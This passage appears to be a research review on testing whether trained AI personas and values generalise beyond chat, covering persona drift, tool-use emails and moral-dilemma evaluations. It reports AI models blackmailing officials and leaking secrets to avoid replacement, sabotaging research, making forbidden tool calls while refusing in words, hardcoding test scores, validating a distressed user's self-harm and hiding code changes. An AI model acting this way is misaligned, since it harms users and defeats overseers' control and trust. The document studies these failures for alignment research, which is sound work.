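Three judge models compared the replies with reference replies, and the win rate fell further as the test data became less like the training data.

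Li, Lang and colleagues also proposed a measure of this loss that doesn't need a judge. It uses mutual information, written $I$, which is how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. For a given set of conversations they calculate

$$\text{R-EMI} = I(X_R; Y_\theta) - I(X_R; Y),$$

where $Y_\theta$ is the model's reply and $Y$ is the reference reply. $X_R$ is the input (the user, the character and the conversation so far) together with a written analysis of what a good reply needs. A model that gives much the same reply whatever the character would have a low score. The loss, called R-EMID, is the R-EMI on familiar data minus the R-EMI on new data.

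Across 121 combinations of model and test set, R-EMI correlated at 0.78 with the judges' win rates. R-EMID correlated at only 0.46 with the drop in win rate, so the measure is better at showing how well a model plays a character than how much worse it does in a new setting.

Li, Lang and colleagues conclude that new users pose the greatest risk, based on an upper limit they derived for R-EMID, but the differences are small. In their worked example with Qwen3 4B, the limit was about 0.11 for new users and 0.10 for altered conversations. The new users also changed the language of the whole conversation, whereas the longer conversations reused familiar material and had only eight turns. This is a good reason to test a persona in other languages, but it doesn't show that long conversations are safe.

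Rewording a prompt can also break a pattern that holds on new questions. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Do Persona Effects Generalize in Language Models?*, prompted models to answer as people with particular attributes, such as a high or low tolerance for risk. Each question offered two answers, A and B. The effect of an attribute was the change in the log odds of A when only that attribute changed:

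$$d = \log\frac{p(A\mid v_1)}{p(B\mid v_1)} - \log\frac{p(A\mid v_2)}{p(B\mid v_2)},$$

where $v_1$ and $v_2$ are two values of the attribute. The team measured 57 attributes in seven models before and after post-training. For each attribute and type of task, they estimated a gain, the factor by which training had multiplied the effect.

In six of the seven models, gains fitted on 181 questions predicted the effects on 45 new questions better than a single multiplier for all attributes, although the improvement was statistically clear in only two models. But the gains often failed to carry over to other settings. When the team reworded the prompts, newly fitted gains did better than rescaled old ones in all six models tested. Gains taken from another model and rescaled did worse than a single multiplier in 40 of 42 cases.

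Surrounding text mattered even more. In models without post-training, Zhou and colleagues found that a trait placed inside a full description of a person kept only 2% to 10% of the effect it had alone. These results come from forced choices and prompted traits, so the percentages don't apply to a trained persona. But they show that success on new questions in one format can be poor evidence of success in another.

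### Requests to drop the character

Maiya and colleagues tested whether their personas were more than role-play that a user could switch off. They had every model answer, in character, 500 prompts from PURE-DOVE, a dataset they hadn't used for training. They then generated the answers again eight times, each time adding a different instruction to all the prompts. One was "DO NOT ROLE-PLAY. Respond naturally only." Another was to answer in the style of a helpful, honest and harmless AI assistant.

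To score the replies, they fine-tuned a small language model as a classifier to assign each reply to one of the 11 personas. They compared four ways of producing a persona: a system prompt containing the constitution, activation steering, DPO alone, and DPO followed by the introspective stage. Activation steering adds a fixed vector to a model's activations (the numbers it computes internally) as it writes. They derived the vector by comparing activations on replies written with and without the constitution.

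Personas from system prompts were the most brittle, and the models often reverted to sounding like a generic assistant. Steering held up much better in Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 4B but did poorly in Qwen 2.5 7B. Fine-tuned models scored highest on average, and adding the introspective stage improved on DPO alone.

A high score on this test isn't always desirable. If a model is sarcastic by default, a request to respond as its real self gives it no reason to stop. But another of the eight instructions politely asked for a neutral tone, and a model that stays sarcastic then is ignoring a reasonable request. The developer in the opening example would probably want the assistant to tone down its warmth when asked but remain candid. An average over all eight instructions can't show whether it does both.

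Companies that build products on a model often add their own system prompts, which may conflict with the persona without mentioning it. In *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied how behaviour learned under one system prompt spreads to others. They fine-tuned 120 models, covering two base models, four behaviours (such as sycophancy and mentioning goblins) and 15 system prompts. For each model, they subtracted the average rate of the behaviour under other prompts from its rate under the training prompt, so a larger difference meant that the behaviour had spread less.

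Behaviour spread more widely when the model's activations under the training prompt were close to its activations with no system prompt. The distance between the two, measured before fine-tuning, correlated with the narrowness of the behaviour at an average of 0.72 for Qwen3 4B and 0.59 for Llama 3.1 8B. This supports Maiya and colleagues' choice to leave the system prompt out of the training data.

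A strong opposing prompt can suppress most of a trained behaviour. Zhao and colleagues trained Qwen3 4B, without a system prompt, to accept harmful requests, and it then accepted all of them. When a system prompt told it to refuse, it accepted 26%, while the original model accepted none under the same prompt. Similarly, a persona could be a model's default but appear in only a minority of replies when a company's instructions oppose it.

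### When another model wrote the first reply

Maiya and colleagues also tested whether a trained model shows its persona when a different model wrote the first reply. The original model, before any character training, answered each of the 500 prompts. The user's next message was "Tell me more", and the trained model wrote the second reply. Users create a similar situation when they switch models mid-conversation or paste in a chat with another assistant.

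The same classifiers scored the second replies, and the team reported F1 scores averaged over the 11 personas. For the poetic persona, recall $R$ is the share of the poetic model's replies that the classifier labels poetic. Precision $P$ is the share of all replies labelled poetic that really came from the poetic model. F1 combines them:

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}.$$

If the classifier labels 300 of the poetic model's 500 replies poetic, and none of the other models' replies, then $P = 1$, $R = 0.6$ and $F_1 = 0.75$. Precision matters because the classifier has no category for an ordinary assistant. If it labelled every bland reply "loving", the loving persona would have high recall even if its model had gone back to sounding ordinary, but low precision would reduce its $F_1$.

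| F1 on the second reply | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B | Gemma 3 4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| After DPO alone | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.84 |
| After DPO and introspective training | 0.95 | 0.86 | 0.95 |

After DPO alone, the models usually stayed in character, but they copied the ordinary assistant's voice from the first reply more often than models that also had introspective training. The added training removed 59% to 76% of the shortfall from a perfect score.

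A developer who judges a persona by its DPO accuracy would miss both the weakness and the improvement. Single-message pairs contain no earlier reply for the model to copy, so accuracy could be 95% for all three models while their second-turn scores ranged from 0.66 to 0.84. The accuracy is also measured on a checkpoint that later training will change. A persona that looks fragile after DPO may become robust, so the developer should repeat the test on the final model.

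The cause of the improvement is less clear. The introspective stage added about eight million tokens of in-character text, including the models' conversations with themselves. Both speakers in those conversations were in character, so the models hadn't practised recovering from another voice. But more in-character conversation of any kind might have helped as much as self-reflection did. Maiya and colleagues suggest varying the amount, diversity and source of the introspective data to find out. Training on the same number of ordinary in-character conversations instead would be a useful control.

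### What the classifier can detect

The classifiers learned each persona from the models' own replies to the same 500 prompts, without the added instructions. They can therefore show that a model still sounds as it did in those replies, but not that it ever matched its constitution. If DPO had taught the loving model a stock phrase instead of kindness, a classifier could learn the phrase and give the model a high score for repeating it. Maiya and colleagues warn of possible bias and circularity in other tests they scored with models, and recommend human raters and additional judges, which would help here too.

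Style is also easier to detect than values. A few words are often enough to tell a poetic reply from a mathematical one, but the flourishing, loving and misaligned personas are harder to tell apart because all three can sound helpful. An average over all 11 personas can hide a failure on these three. For example, an average F1 of 0.79 could come from 0.36 on each of these three and 0.95 on each of the other eight.

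The developer in the opening example could adapt the second-turn test to measure candour. The original model would praise a bad poem in the first reply, and the user would ask to hear more. A candid model should then correct the praise, even though this contradicts the first reply. A judge would score whether the second reply points out the poem's main fault and, separately, how warm it is.

### Long and emotional conversations

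Personas set by a system prompt can fade quickly. According to *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026), earlier research found significant drift within eight rounds when Llama 2 70B talked to itself. One proposed explanation, described in *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026), is that as a conversation grows, the model attends less to the original instruction relative to everything that follows. A trained persona doesn't rely on such an instruction, but models can also drift from the default character that training gave them.

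In January 2026, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, measured this kind of drift inside three models, Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. They prompted each model to play 275 roles, such as a consultant, a ghost and a jester, and averaged its activations over the replies in which it took on each role. They did the same for replies in its ordinary voice. The Assistant Axis is the difference between the two:

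$$v = \bar h_{\text{Assistant}} - \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\bar h_k,$$

where $\bar h_{\text{Assistant}}$ is the average activation in the ordinary voice and $\bar h_1,\dots,\bar h_K$ are the averages for the roles. The projection of a new reply's average activation onto $v$ shows how close the model is to its default character. A falling projection over a conversation indicates drift.

The team had other models play the users to produce realistic conversations. They ran 100 conversations of up to 15 turns in each of four areas: coding, writing, therapy-like talk about emotional problems, and philosophical talk about AI. The tested models had no system prompt.

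All three models drifted only slightly from their default persona in coding and writing conversations but moved far from it in therapy-like and philosophical ones. The pattern was the same whichever of three models played the user.

The coding conversations could run just as long, so length alone doesn't explain this. The content of the user's latest message accounted for 53% to 77% of the variation in the next reply's position on the axis. Requests for checklists, technical explanations and edits kept the model near its default. Emotional disclosures, demands that it describe its inner experience, and requests for a particular literary voice moved it away. A developer can therefore test for much of this effect with single messages, which is easy to do, although in real conversations the messages depend on what came before.

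Lu and colleagues found that the persona stayed stable in coding, but they tested only fifteen turns, which is short for some uses. *ContextEcho* (2026), a benchmark for persona drift, includes a coding session of 1,242 turns. Lu and colleagues also used older open-weight models without reasoning training, and their simulated users may not behave like people in distress.

### Whether drift changes behaviour

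A change in activations matters to users only if replies change too. To test whether they do, Lu and colleagues used role prompts to put models at different positions on the axis. They asked each model an unrelated question, then a harmful one, such as how to carry out a ransomware attack. The further the first reply was from the default, the more often the second was harmful, with a correlation of 0.39 to 0.52. Position therefore accounted for only 15% to 27% of the variation. The angel and demon roles were about equally far from the default, but models playing the demon gave more harmful replies.

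That test used assigned roles rather than gradual drift. To study drift, the team examined a few conversations in detail. In one, Qwen 3 32B encouraged a user's belief that they were uncovering a new theory of AI consciousness, and called the user "a pioneer of the new kind of mind". In another, Llama 3.3 70B came to endorse a distressed user's wish to leave the world behind.

The researchers then replayed the conversations with a method that keeps activations from moving too far from the default:

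$$h \leftarrow h - v\,\min\big(\langle h, v\rangle - \tau,\ 0\big).$$

Here $h$ is the activation at one layer, $v$ is the axis scaled to length 1, and $\langle h, v\rangle$ is the projection of $h$ onto the axis. The formula raises any projection below $\tau$ to $\tau$ and leaves the others unchanged. Given the same user messages with this limit applied, the models gave more measured replies and suggested that the distressed users talk to other people. On prompts that used role-play to obtain harmful answers, the method reduced harmful replies by nearly 60% without hurting overall performance on four benchmarks. This is good evidence that position on the axis affects behaviour, though the researchers replayed only a few conversations, which they had chosen to show the problem.

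None of the three models had been through separate character training. The developer of a model that had would need to build a new axis from that model's own ordinary replies. In Llama 3.3 70B, sarcasm and flippancy were among the traits least like the default assistant, so a model trained to be sarcastic might start far from the default even when in character.

If a warm and candid assistant fails in an emotional conversation, it will probably stay warm but stop being candid. When a user withdrew from other people, Qwen 3 32B replied "I will be with you forever" and wrote that it would never ask the user to change. A judge scoring only warmth might rate that reply as strongly in character. The developer could write messages in which a distressed user is about to make a harmful decision, and score the replies for candour separately from warmth. Sending the same messages at the start of a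 chat and again after fifty turns would show how much the length of the conversation contributes to any failure.

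## Whether a persona trained in chat carries over to tool use and moral dilemmas

All the tests in the previous section took place in chat. Assistants now also work as agents, calling tools such as a file search or an email program until they finish a task. A model that is warm and candid in chat may write differently when it works this way. It may also face choices that rarely come up in conversation, such as whether to harm someone to reach its goal.

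### Emails written while using tools

The most direct test of a trained persona outside chat is a small study posted on the forum LessWrong in 2026. Using the models that Maiya and colleagues had released, a researcher compared how clearly the personas came through in chat and in emails. The study covered all three base models and ten of the eleven personas, leaving out the misaligned one because the researcher couldn't access its weights.

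For the chat half, each model answered 300 PURE-DOVE prompts without a system prompt. For the email half, the same model received a long system prompt that listed its tools and described its situation, followed by a task from a user. It called tools and received simulated results until it sent an email. The researcher then gave the email's text to the classifiers that Maiya and colleagues had trained to tell the personas apart.

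| Checkpoint | Average F1 in chat | Average F1 in emails |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | Not applicable | About 0.09 (chance) |
| After DPO alone | 0.66–0.84 (Maiya and colleagues' second-reply test) | 0.18–0.26 |
| After DPO and introspective training | 0.86–0.94 | 0.29–0.55 |

Each range covers the three base models. Guessing among eleven categories would score about 0.09, so the personas were still detectable in the emails, but much less so than in chat. Some personas were far easier to detect than others. Both training stages made the personas more detectable, though DPO alone raised scores only slightly above chance. A developer who stopped after DPO could have seen high reward accuracy and a recognizable persona in chat, yet had a model whose emails sounded almost generic.

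A commenter on the post objected that models may tone down their character in any email, with or without tools. The researcher therefore removed the tool-related parts of the system prompt and asked the models to draft the email instead of sending it. Most of the gap came from the tool setting, and a smaller part from the email format. This also makes it unlikely that the classifiers failed mainly because they were trained on chat replies and not on emails. But the tool setting includes a longer system prompt, structured commands and several steps of work, and the follow-up doesn't separate their effects.

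When a persona mainly concerns manner, a low score isn't always a failure, because toning the persona down could reflect good judgment. A sarcastic colleague would probably write a plain email to a client, and a model may have good reason to be more formal in a message it sends than in a draft the user will check.

That defence doesn't work for candour. If the assistant in the opening example finds that sales fell by 12%, its email to the user's manager should mention the fall, however formal the email is. The classifiers can't test this, because they recognize only a persona's overall voice. A developer could plant an awkward fact in the tool results, have the model write the email, and check whether the fact appears.

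### What a model writes and what it does

An agent's character also shows in which tools it calls, and these calls may not match what it says. In *Mind the GAP*, Cartagena and Teixeira (2026) gave six leading models simulated tools in settings such as pharmacy, finance and law, and asked them for things they shouldn't do. One model said it had to follow data protection protocols, but it had called the tools that retrieve and export patient data. Even when the system prompt told the models to check that each action was authorized, they refused in words but made a forbidden call in 219 cases.

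Some of these cases are less alarming than they sound, because Cartagena and Teixeira scored the reply that came after all the tool calls. A model that opened the records, saw what they contained and then declined to share them is counted among them. *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents* (2026) describes the same combination of compliant language and unsafe actions. Neither study trained a persona, but both support scoring an agent's actions separately from its writing.

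In *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents* (September 2026), Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues trained a trait and tested it through tool calls. They wanted models to be moderately cautious with their own money. Such a model would take a sure $40 over a coin flip for $100, but a 75% chance of $600 over a sure $5. The team wrote this trait into a constitution and put it in the system prompt of a frozen copy of the model, which served as the teacher. The model in training answered open-ended prompts, and training moved its probabilities toward the teacher's. The prompts never included the benchmark's format, a menu of options with numerical odds.

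For comparison, the team trained other models directly on that format, including one with DPO on 600 pairs. They then made four variants of the format: one placed the decision inside a longer piece of work, one required a tool call, one replaced the numbers with words such as "likely", and one removed the menu and let the model divide a budget.

On two Qwen models, the best character-trained versions made the moderately cautious choice 90% and 95% of the time across these four formats, compared with 46% to 57% for the models trained on menus. Without a menu, the DPO model and the others trained on the benchmark often answered in their old template and put the whole budget on the gamble. But on two Gemma models, training on menus worked at least as well as character training. The Qwen figures are somewhat biased toward character training, because they come from the best of twelve constitutions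 and each new format had only about 70 questions.

The study shows that training a model on 600 pairs in a single format can teach it to answer in that format without teaching it the preference behind the answers, though this doesn't always happen.

### Teaching Claude through other people's dilemmas

The largest public body of evidence on moral dilemmas comes from Anthropic's attempts to fix a failure in its own models. In some of Anthropic's original tests of what it calls agentic misalignment, a model learned that its company planned to replace it, as in the email-agent test from *Model Spec Midtraining*. In others, the company's new direction conflicted with the harmless business goal it had given the model. Models from every developer tested sometimes took harmful actions, such as blackmailing an official or leaking secrets to a competitor.

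In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) considered three explanations for such acts by the Claude 4 models: the company's training in good behaviour had accidentally rewarded the acts, training for other abilities had generalized badly, or the training in good behaviour had a gap. They concluded that the gap was the main cause. Nearly all of that training had consisted of chats without tools. This had been enough for models that people mainly used for chat, but it didn't prepare the Claude 4 models for these scenarios.

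The team suspects that in such unfamiliar situations, a model falls back on what it learned in pretraining about how AIs behave, including in science fiction. In one test, Claude Sonnet 4 behaved worse when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude, which suggests its good behaviour was partly tied to the Claude character.

Kutasov and colleagues first tried to reduce harmful choices by fine-tuning Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 transcripts in which the assistant turned down the harmful option in generated scenarios similar to the tests. Averaged over tests of blackmail, research sabotage and framing someone for a crime, the rate of harmful choices fell only from 22% to 15%. Selecting transcripts with the preference model from Anthropic's ordinary training worked even worse. They think the preference model was poor at identifying good behaviour in this setting.

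They then changed the responses by adding a system prompt while generating the transcripts. The prompt described, for example, an assistant that is deeply opposed to deception and leaves final decisions to people. They removed it before training. In the new transcripts, the assistant still turned down the harmful option but more often explained the ethics of the situation. Training on these transcripts reduced the rate to about 3%.

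The best dataset put the user, rather than Claude, in the dilemma. In one example, a user in charge of a power grid's cybersecurity asks whether to let automated defences act on a larger share of the network without human approval. Claude declines to pick a number, asks what caused an earlier automated blackout, and suggests ways to speed up approvals without removing them. Most of the prompts were ordinary requests for advice, and Claude had no tools and faced no threat.

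| Training data | Tokens | Harmful choices on the tests |
|---|---|---|
| No extra training | None | 22% |
| Test-like scenarios, harmful option turned down | 30 million | 15% |
| Test-like scenarios, with ethical reasoning | About 30 million | 3% |
| More of the same | 85 million | 1% |
| Advice to users with dilemmas | 3 million | 1% |

The advice data matched the largest test-like dataset with about 1/28 as many tokens. Its quality depended on a final step in which Claude compared each response with the relevant part of its constitution and rewrote the response. Without that step, the rate was 19%.

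The difference between 15% and 3% also matters for anyone who relies on preference pairs. Both datasets showed the assistant making the right choice in nearly the same situations, and the improvement came from how the responses explained that choice. If a developer had turned each dataset into pairs that recorded which action was better, with the good response chosen and a harmful one rejected, models trained on either set could probably have ranked almost all the held-out pairs correctly.

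### Why a low rate on the test can mislead

Kutasov and colleagues also ran a broader automated audit. The model trained on advice had the best overall score for misaligned behaviour, ahead of the models trained on test-like scenarios, including the one trained on 85 million tokens. Training on test-like scenarios had improved the test result without a matching improvement in the audit.

Suppose a model makes a harmful choice 22% of the time in each of ten kinds of dilemma, and the developer can test only one kind. Before any training on that kind, the test result is a good guide to the other nine. The developer then trains the model on the tested kind, and the rate there falls to 1% while the other nine stay at 22%, so the average across all ten is still 19.9%. The test remains accurate for its own kind of dilemma, but it no longer represents the rest. If the developer had instead trained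 on something quite different and the rate on the tested kind had fallen to 1%, the other nine would probably have improved too.

Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 4.5's blackmail rate fell almost to zero after training on scenarios similar to the test. But in situations far from that training, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5 or the two Claude 4.6 models, which weren't trained on those scenarios. Claude Sonnet 4.5 also did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.6 on *AM-Bench* (2026), an outside benchmark. It behaved acceptably and reasoned fully about the situation in 85.4% of its responses, compared with 99.5% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. These models differ in many other ways, so the gap can't be attributed to the test-like scenarios alone.

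The advice data may not be as far from the tests as they look. Before generating them, the team gave Claude a summary of the problem, which said that models would take extreme action to advance their own interests. The team also tried many versions of its datasets against the same tests, and repeatedly choosing between versions this way can inflate a result, as it can with a held-out split. The broader audit gives some protection against this, but it also covers a limited set of failures. A later post on Anthropic's alignment blog describes four other failures in simulated deployments: an agent altering records, hiding a code change, mislabelling a transcript and coaching a person it was working through.

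A persona developer could easily make the same mistake. If the emails in the LessWrong test sounded generic, the developer might add a few hundred pairs of emails to the training data. The email score would rise, which would be useful if users want emails, but the score would then be weaker evidence about reports, code reviews and everything else the developer hadn't tested.

### Knowing the constitution and following it

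Kutasov and colleagues also trained base models on synthetic documents about Claude's constitution, such as blog posts and podcast transcripts, and on fictional stories about AIs that behave well. They then fine-tuned the models on ordinary chats to teach them to hold a conversation. Most of the documents had nothing to do with blackmail, but a large, carefully built set reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%.

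To check whether the models had memorized the constitution without acting on it, the team tested many experimental models on recall of the constitution, open-ended questions about values, and blackmail. Models that recalled the constitution better also tended to answer the open-ended questions better and blackmail less. This is evidence that the models learned more from the documents than how to recite the constitution. But the models had trained on different amounts of text, and more text could have improved all three scores separately. Later reinforcement learning also improved recall without improving the answers to open-ended questions.

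In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) trained GLM-4.5-Air, a model with about 110 billion parameters, on documents about a fictional charter for assigning ships to trade routes. They then fine-tuned it on 8,192 assignments in which following the charter and making the most money led to the same choice. When the two later conflicted, the model followed the charter 90% of the time.

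In a second version, the team replaced 164 of the fine-tuning examples, or 2%, with ones that put profit first. That model followed the charter only 13% of the time. Yet in chat, the two models recalled the charter about equally well and endorsed it at similar rates, so asking them about their values would not have revealed the difference. Recall may therefore help predict behavior across models that differ mainly in how many documents they were trained on, but predict it poorly when other training conflicts with those documents.

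The models in *Teaching Claude Why* also answered differently when asked what Claude thinks than when asked what "you" think. Fine-tuning on well-written answers in line with the constitution didn't remove this gap, which was still present in Claude Opus 4.5. Kutasov and colleagues take it as a sign that the models don't fully identify with the Claude character. So a model can describe the intended character accurately and still describe itself differently.

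### OpenAI's documents about aligned AI

OpenAI also tried training on documents, with much less success. Its March 2026 study used a model, about the size of o4-mini, that had finished pretraining but had no chat or reasoning training yet. In a stage called midtraining, OpenAI trained one copy on 230,000 documents, about 340 million tokens, in which AIs faced a choice and behaved well. A second copy trained on similar documents in which the AIs behaved badly, and a third skipped midtraining. All three then received the same training in mathematical reasoning, coding and answering questions, with no safety training.

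The effect depended on how closely the test resembled the documents:

- On multiple-choice questions from which the documents had been developed, the model that read about good AIs scored highest and the one that read about bad AIs scored lowest. The gap was smaller on questions based on a textbook.
- On seven chat tests, the two models usually scored about the same. The main exceptions were a blackmail scenario, where the good-AI documents led to better behaviour, and a test of concern for human well-being, where the *bad*-AI documents did.
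- On tests in which the model acted as an agent, such as coding tasks that it could pass only by cheating, the average scores of all three models were not significantly different.

Chat scores were at least as good after training on documents about either good or bad AIs as after training on neither. OpenAI suggests that training on text about AI alignment may have made the subject more prominent in the models, however the AIs in the documents behaved. If so, part of the apparent benefit of the documents about good AIs came from their topic rather than the behavior they described, an effect that would have gone unnoticed without the model trained on documents about bad AIs.

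A developer who checked only the multiple-choice questions would have concluded that the documents worked. Those questions play the same role as held-out preference pairs from the same pipeline as the training pairs.

### OpenAI's rewards for beneficial traits

Three months later, another OpenAI team reported nearly the opposite result with a different method. In *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) chose 15 traits, including truthfulness, fairness and openness to correction. They generated realistic conversations that tested each trait in 12 domains such as health, law and engineering, each with criteria for a good response. These conversations made up 5% of the model's reinforcement learning data, and the other 95% was standard. A baseline model received the same amount of training on standard data alone.

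The trained model did better than the baseline on 44 of 53 outside tests, and its average improvement across all 53 was 9.1 percentage points. It did significantly better on 30 tests and significantly worse on three. The tests included agent tasks and deceptive use of tools, although the team hadn't trained the traits in tool use. In one example, a user wanted to improve a program that detects abusive comments, and its tests required only a high score. The baseline model proposed making the program report a fixed high score, while the trained model proposed building a better detector.

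In a stricter experiment, a model trained only on conversations about health beat the baseline on 17 of 19 tests unrelated to health. On impossible coding tasks, its score for avoiding cheating rose from 0.136 to 0.400.

The team checked other explanations for the gains. When they kept the conversations but rewarded general helpfulness instead of the traits, none of ten representative tests improved significantly, so the gains came from the reward, not the topics. The trained model refused more often than the baseline on the alignment tests (23.9% of responses versus 13.2%), but it still did better on 19 of 20 tests when the team counted only questions that neither model refused. It also did better on 14 of 16 tests based on real user conversations, which makes it less likely that it had only learned to recognize tests. The average gain there was smaller, at 3.6 points.

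The reported error bars reflect the choice of test questions, not variation between training runs, so some of the differences could change with another random seed. Jagadeesh and colleagues also acknowledge that the tests may share more with the training traits than their topics suggest. Cheating on a coding task and inventing a medical citation look different, but a general tendency toward honesty would reduce both, and persona developers should hope for that kind of generalization.

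### What might explain the difference

The studies differ in several ways at once, so they can't isolate a single cause.

| | Anthropic's advice data | OpenAI's documents | OpenAI's trait rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the model trained on | Its own side of conversations with users | Documents about other AIs | Its own responses, scored for each trait |
| Amount | 3 million tokens | 340 million tokens | 5% of reinforcement learning data |
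| Later training | None in the main comparison | Reasoning and coding, without safety training | None in the main comparison |
| Result far from the training data | Harmful choices fell from 22% to 1% | No clear effect on agent tasks | Better on 44 of 53 tests |

Variety in the situations that call for a trait may matter more than variety in topic. OpenAI's documents came in many forms, including news articles and film plots, but they all described an AI choosing between a good and a bad action in similar scenarios. The trait conversations covered many more situations. The health-only result shows that a model doesn't need examples from every domain. Even superficial variety can help, though. When Kutasov and colleagues added tool descriptions and more varied system prompts to chat-based safety training, models improved faster on the dilemma tests, although the tools were never useful for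 the task.

Giving reasons with actions clearly helped in *Teaching Claude Why*. De la Fuente and Conmy (2026) tested the idea on a very simple habit in *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models*. They fine-tuned a small model on maths answers that ended with the result in a box, then asked it questions that weren't about maths. It boxed 10.3% of its answers. When each training response began with a sentence saying that the model always boxes its final answer, it boxed 94.5%. But a neutral sentence that didn't mention boxes still raised the figure to 62.5%, which de la Fuente and Conmy can't explain. Reasons also can't fully account for the difference between the larger studies, because OpenAI's documents also explained why the AI had chosen as it did.

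The two successful methods trained the model's own responses, while the documents described other AIs. Later training probably matters too. OpenAI's models were then trained on maths and code, which did not reinforce what the documents had taught. Kutasov and colleagues followed their documents with reinforcement learning aimed at avoiding harm, and the benefit lasted. In the shipping experiment, Baines and colleagues switched a Gemma 4 model from supervised fine-tuning to reinforcement learning without written reasoning, on tasks where both motives earned the same reward. The increase in charter-following due to the documents fell from 34% to 8%.

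Baines and colleagues found that documents affected the behaviour of models with 12 billion or more parameters, but had no effect on a 4-billion-parameter model at any dose they tried. The models in the email test all had fewer than ten billion parameters, so larger ones might keep their personas better when using tools. The model family can matter as much as size. Dhoot and colleagues found it much easier to train their cautious character into Gemma models than into Qwen models, and Lambert's newsletter, Interconnects, also describes Qwen's built-in personality as harder to change.

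### The missing predictor

None of these studies tested whether held-out preference accuracy predicts behaviour with tools or in dilemmas. Jagadeesh and colleagues came closest. They scored 13 OpenAI models on held-out conversations about seven of the traits and compared those scores with the models' results on other alignment tests. The average rank correlation was 0.25. One test of deception had a correlation of 0.84, but that was among the highest of more than 30 correlations, each based on only 13 models. Held-out scores for the right traits therefore only weakly predicted results on most other tests, even though the scores were based on what the models wrote.

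The models released with *Open Character Training* would make a first test of preference accuracy fairly easy. The LessWrong study has already scored emails from 30 DPO checkpoints, one for each combination of ten personas and three base models. A researcher could generate new preference pairs with the original pipeline, measure each checkpoint's reward accuracy on them, and check whether personas with higher accuracy were more evident in the emails. If nearly all the checkpoints scored above 95%, as the small replication's average suggests they might, accuracy would be unlikely to explain why some personas persisted in tool use and others faded.

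## What it means for a character to be internalized

Suppose the assistant in the opening example passes every test so far, staying warm and candid in long chats, in emails it sends while using tools, and in moral dilemmas. A developer who then says the model has internalized the character could mean at least four things, and a model can satisfy some of them without the others.

### Four meanings and three hard cases

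| What "internalized" can mean | Evidence it calls for |
|---|---|
| The persona is the model's default | Replies to ordinary messages when no prompt describes the persona |
| The persona resists pressure | Replies to users who argue or tell the model to drop the act |
| The persona guides choices that training never covered | Decisions in unfamiliar tasks where the character and some other motive conflict |
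| The model internally represents as true or good what the character would consider true or good | Measurements of the model's activations |

*Believe It or Not* (2025) uses a similar list of criteria (generality, robustness and internal representation) to measure how deeply a model believes an implanted fact. Facts taught through synthetic documents did well on all three, while facts supplied in a prompt had shallower effects. The study covers isolated facts rather than values, but its criteria apply easily to a persona.

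Three hard cases show how a character can meet some of the four meanings of "internalized" but not others. The first is a model that ranks every held-out pair correctly but writes out of character, like model 2 in the bad-poem example, which flattered the user 93% of the time. It flatters by default, so it fails the first meaning. It also fails the next two, because a character that doesn't appear in the model's writing can't hold up under pressure or guide the model's choices. Perfect accuracy doesn't establish the fourth meaning either, since the implicit reward measures how training changed a reply's probability, not whether the model represents the reply as good.

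The second case is an actor-like model, which stays in role everywhere but internally represents the role's beliefs as false. It satisfies the first three meanings but not the fourth, and no conversation would distinguish it from a model that satisfies all four.

The third model holds the character's values but drops its style when the task calls for it. When asked to summarize a contract, it leaves out the friendly banter but still points out the clause that would hurt the user. Its style satisfies only the first meaning, while its values satisfy the first three, and the fourth too if its activations show that it represents candour as good. The developer of a warm and candid assistant probably wants this behaviour, but in a sarcastic persona, whose character is mostly style, it would mean that little of the character had been internalized. The developer should therefore decide before testing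 which statements in the constitution ought to hold in every task.

### Which of two traits a model adopts

To test whether a persona had become the default, Maiya and colleagues had a model silently adopt one of two traits, then had a judge model infer which one. They drew each pair of traits at random from a list of about 150 and took the users' messages from WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations. They also recommend this measure for revising a constitution.

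They turned the judge's 25,000 verdicts into Elo scores, a rating system that comes from chess. On the standard scale, a trait with score $R_i$ should win against one with score $R_j$ with probability

$$P(i \succ j) = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(R_j - R_i)/400}}.$$

This is the Bradley–Terry model with different units. If one trait leads another by 400 points, the model should show the higher-scoring trait in 91% of comparisons between them. With 25,000 judgments, each trait is compared about 330 times, but each pair of traits only about twice, so the scores for single traits are much more reliable than the result for any one pair.

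Before training, the three base models had different preferences. Qwen 2.5 7B was more methodical and formal, Llama 3.1 8B was more colloquial, and Gemma 3 4B was excitable and even anxious. The average rank correlation between their Elo scores was 0.44, and it rose to 0.87 after training on the loving constitution. The scores also spread out, which means the models had developed stronger preferences for and against particular traits. Although the constitutions describe only desired behaviour, training also suppressed opposing traits such as arrogance. Maiya and colleagues take this as a sign that the models learned the spirit of a constitution as well as its wording.

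The rise to 0.87 is good evidence that training gave three different models a similar default. It is weaker evidence that this default is the intended character, because all three learned from replies by the same teacher, GLM 4.5 Air, and could have converged on its habits. GLM 4.5 Air was also the judge. A model that always sounds gentle will appear to choose "gentle" even when it is attempting the other trait. The test therefore measures which traits a model expresses, which may differ from the traits it would choose.

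Maiya and colleagues repeated the test with three instructions: adopt the trait you would most like, adopt the one that feels most like you, or choose at random. The random version can help with the last problem, because if a model showed the same strong preferences when told to choose at random, its persona would be shaping its replies regardless of any choice.

### How much of the character the prompt has to supply

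Another way to test for a default is to see how much a model still depends on a description of its character. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *OSPD*, define an internalization ratio:

$$\text{internalization ratio} = \frac{\text{score with a brief profile}}{\text{score with a full profile}}.$$

One study trained Qwen2.5 7B to play characters from novels, using full and brief profiles. A full profile has about 2,000 tokens and covers the character's history, relationships and way of speaking. A brief one has about 100 tokens and gives little more than a name and core traits. If the model had learned everything in the full profile, it would do equally well with the brief one, and the ratio between its two scores would be 1.

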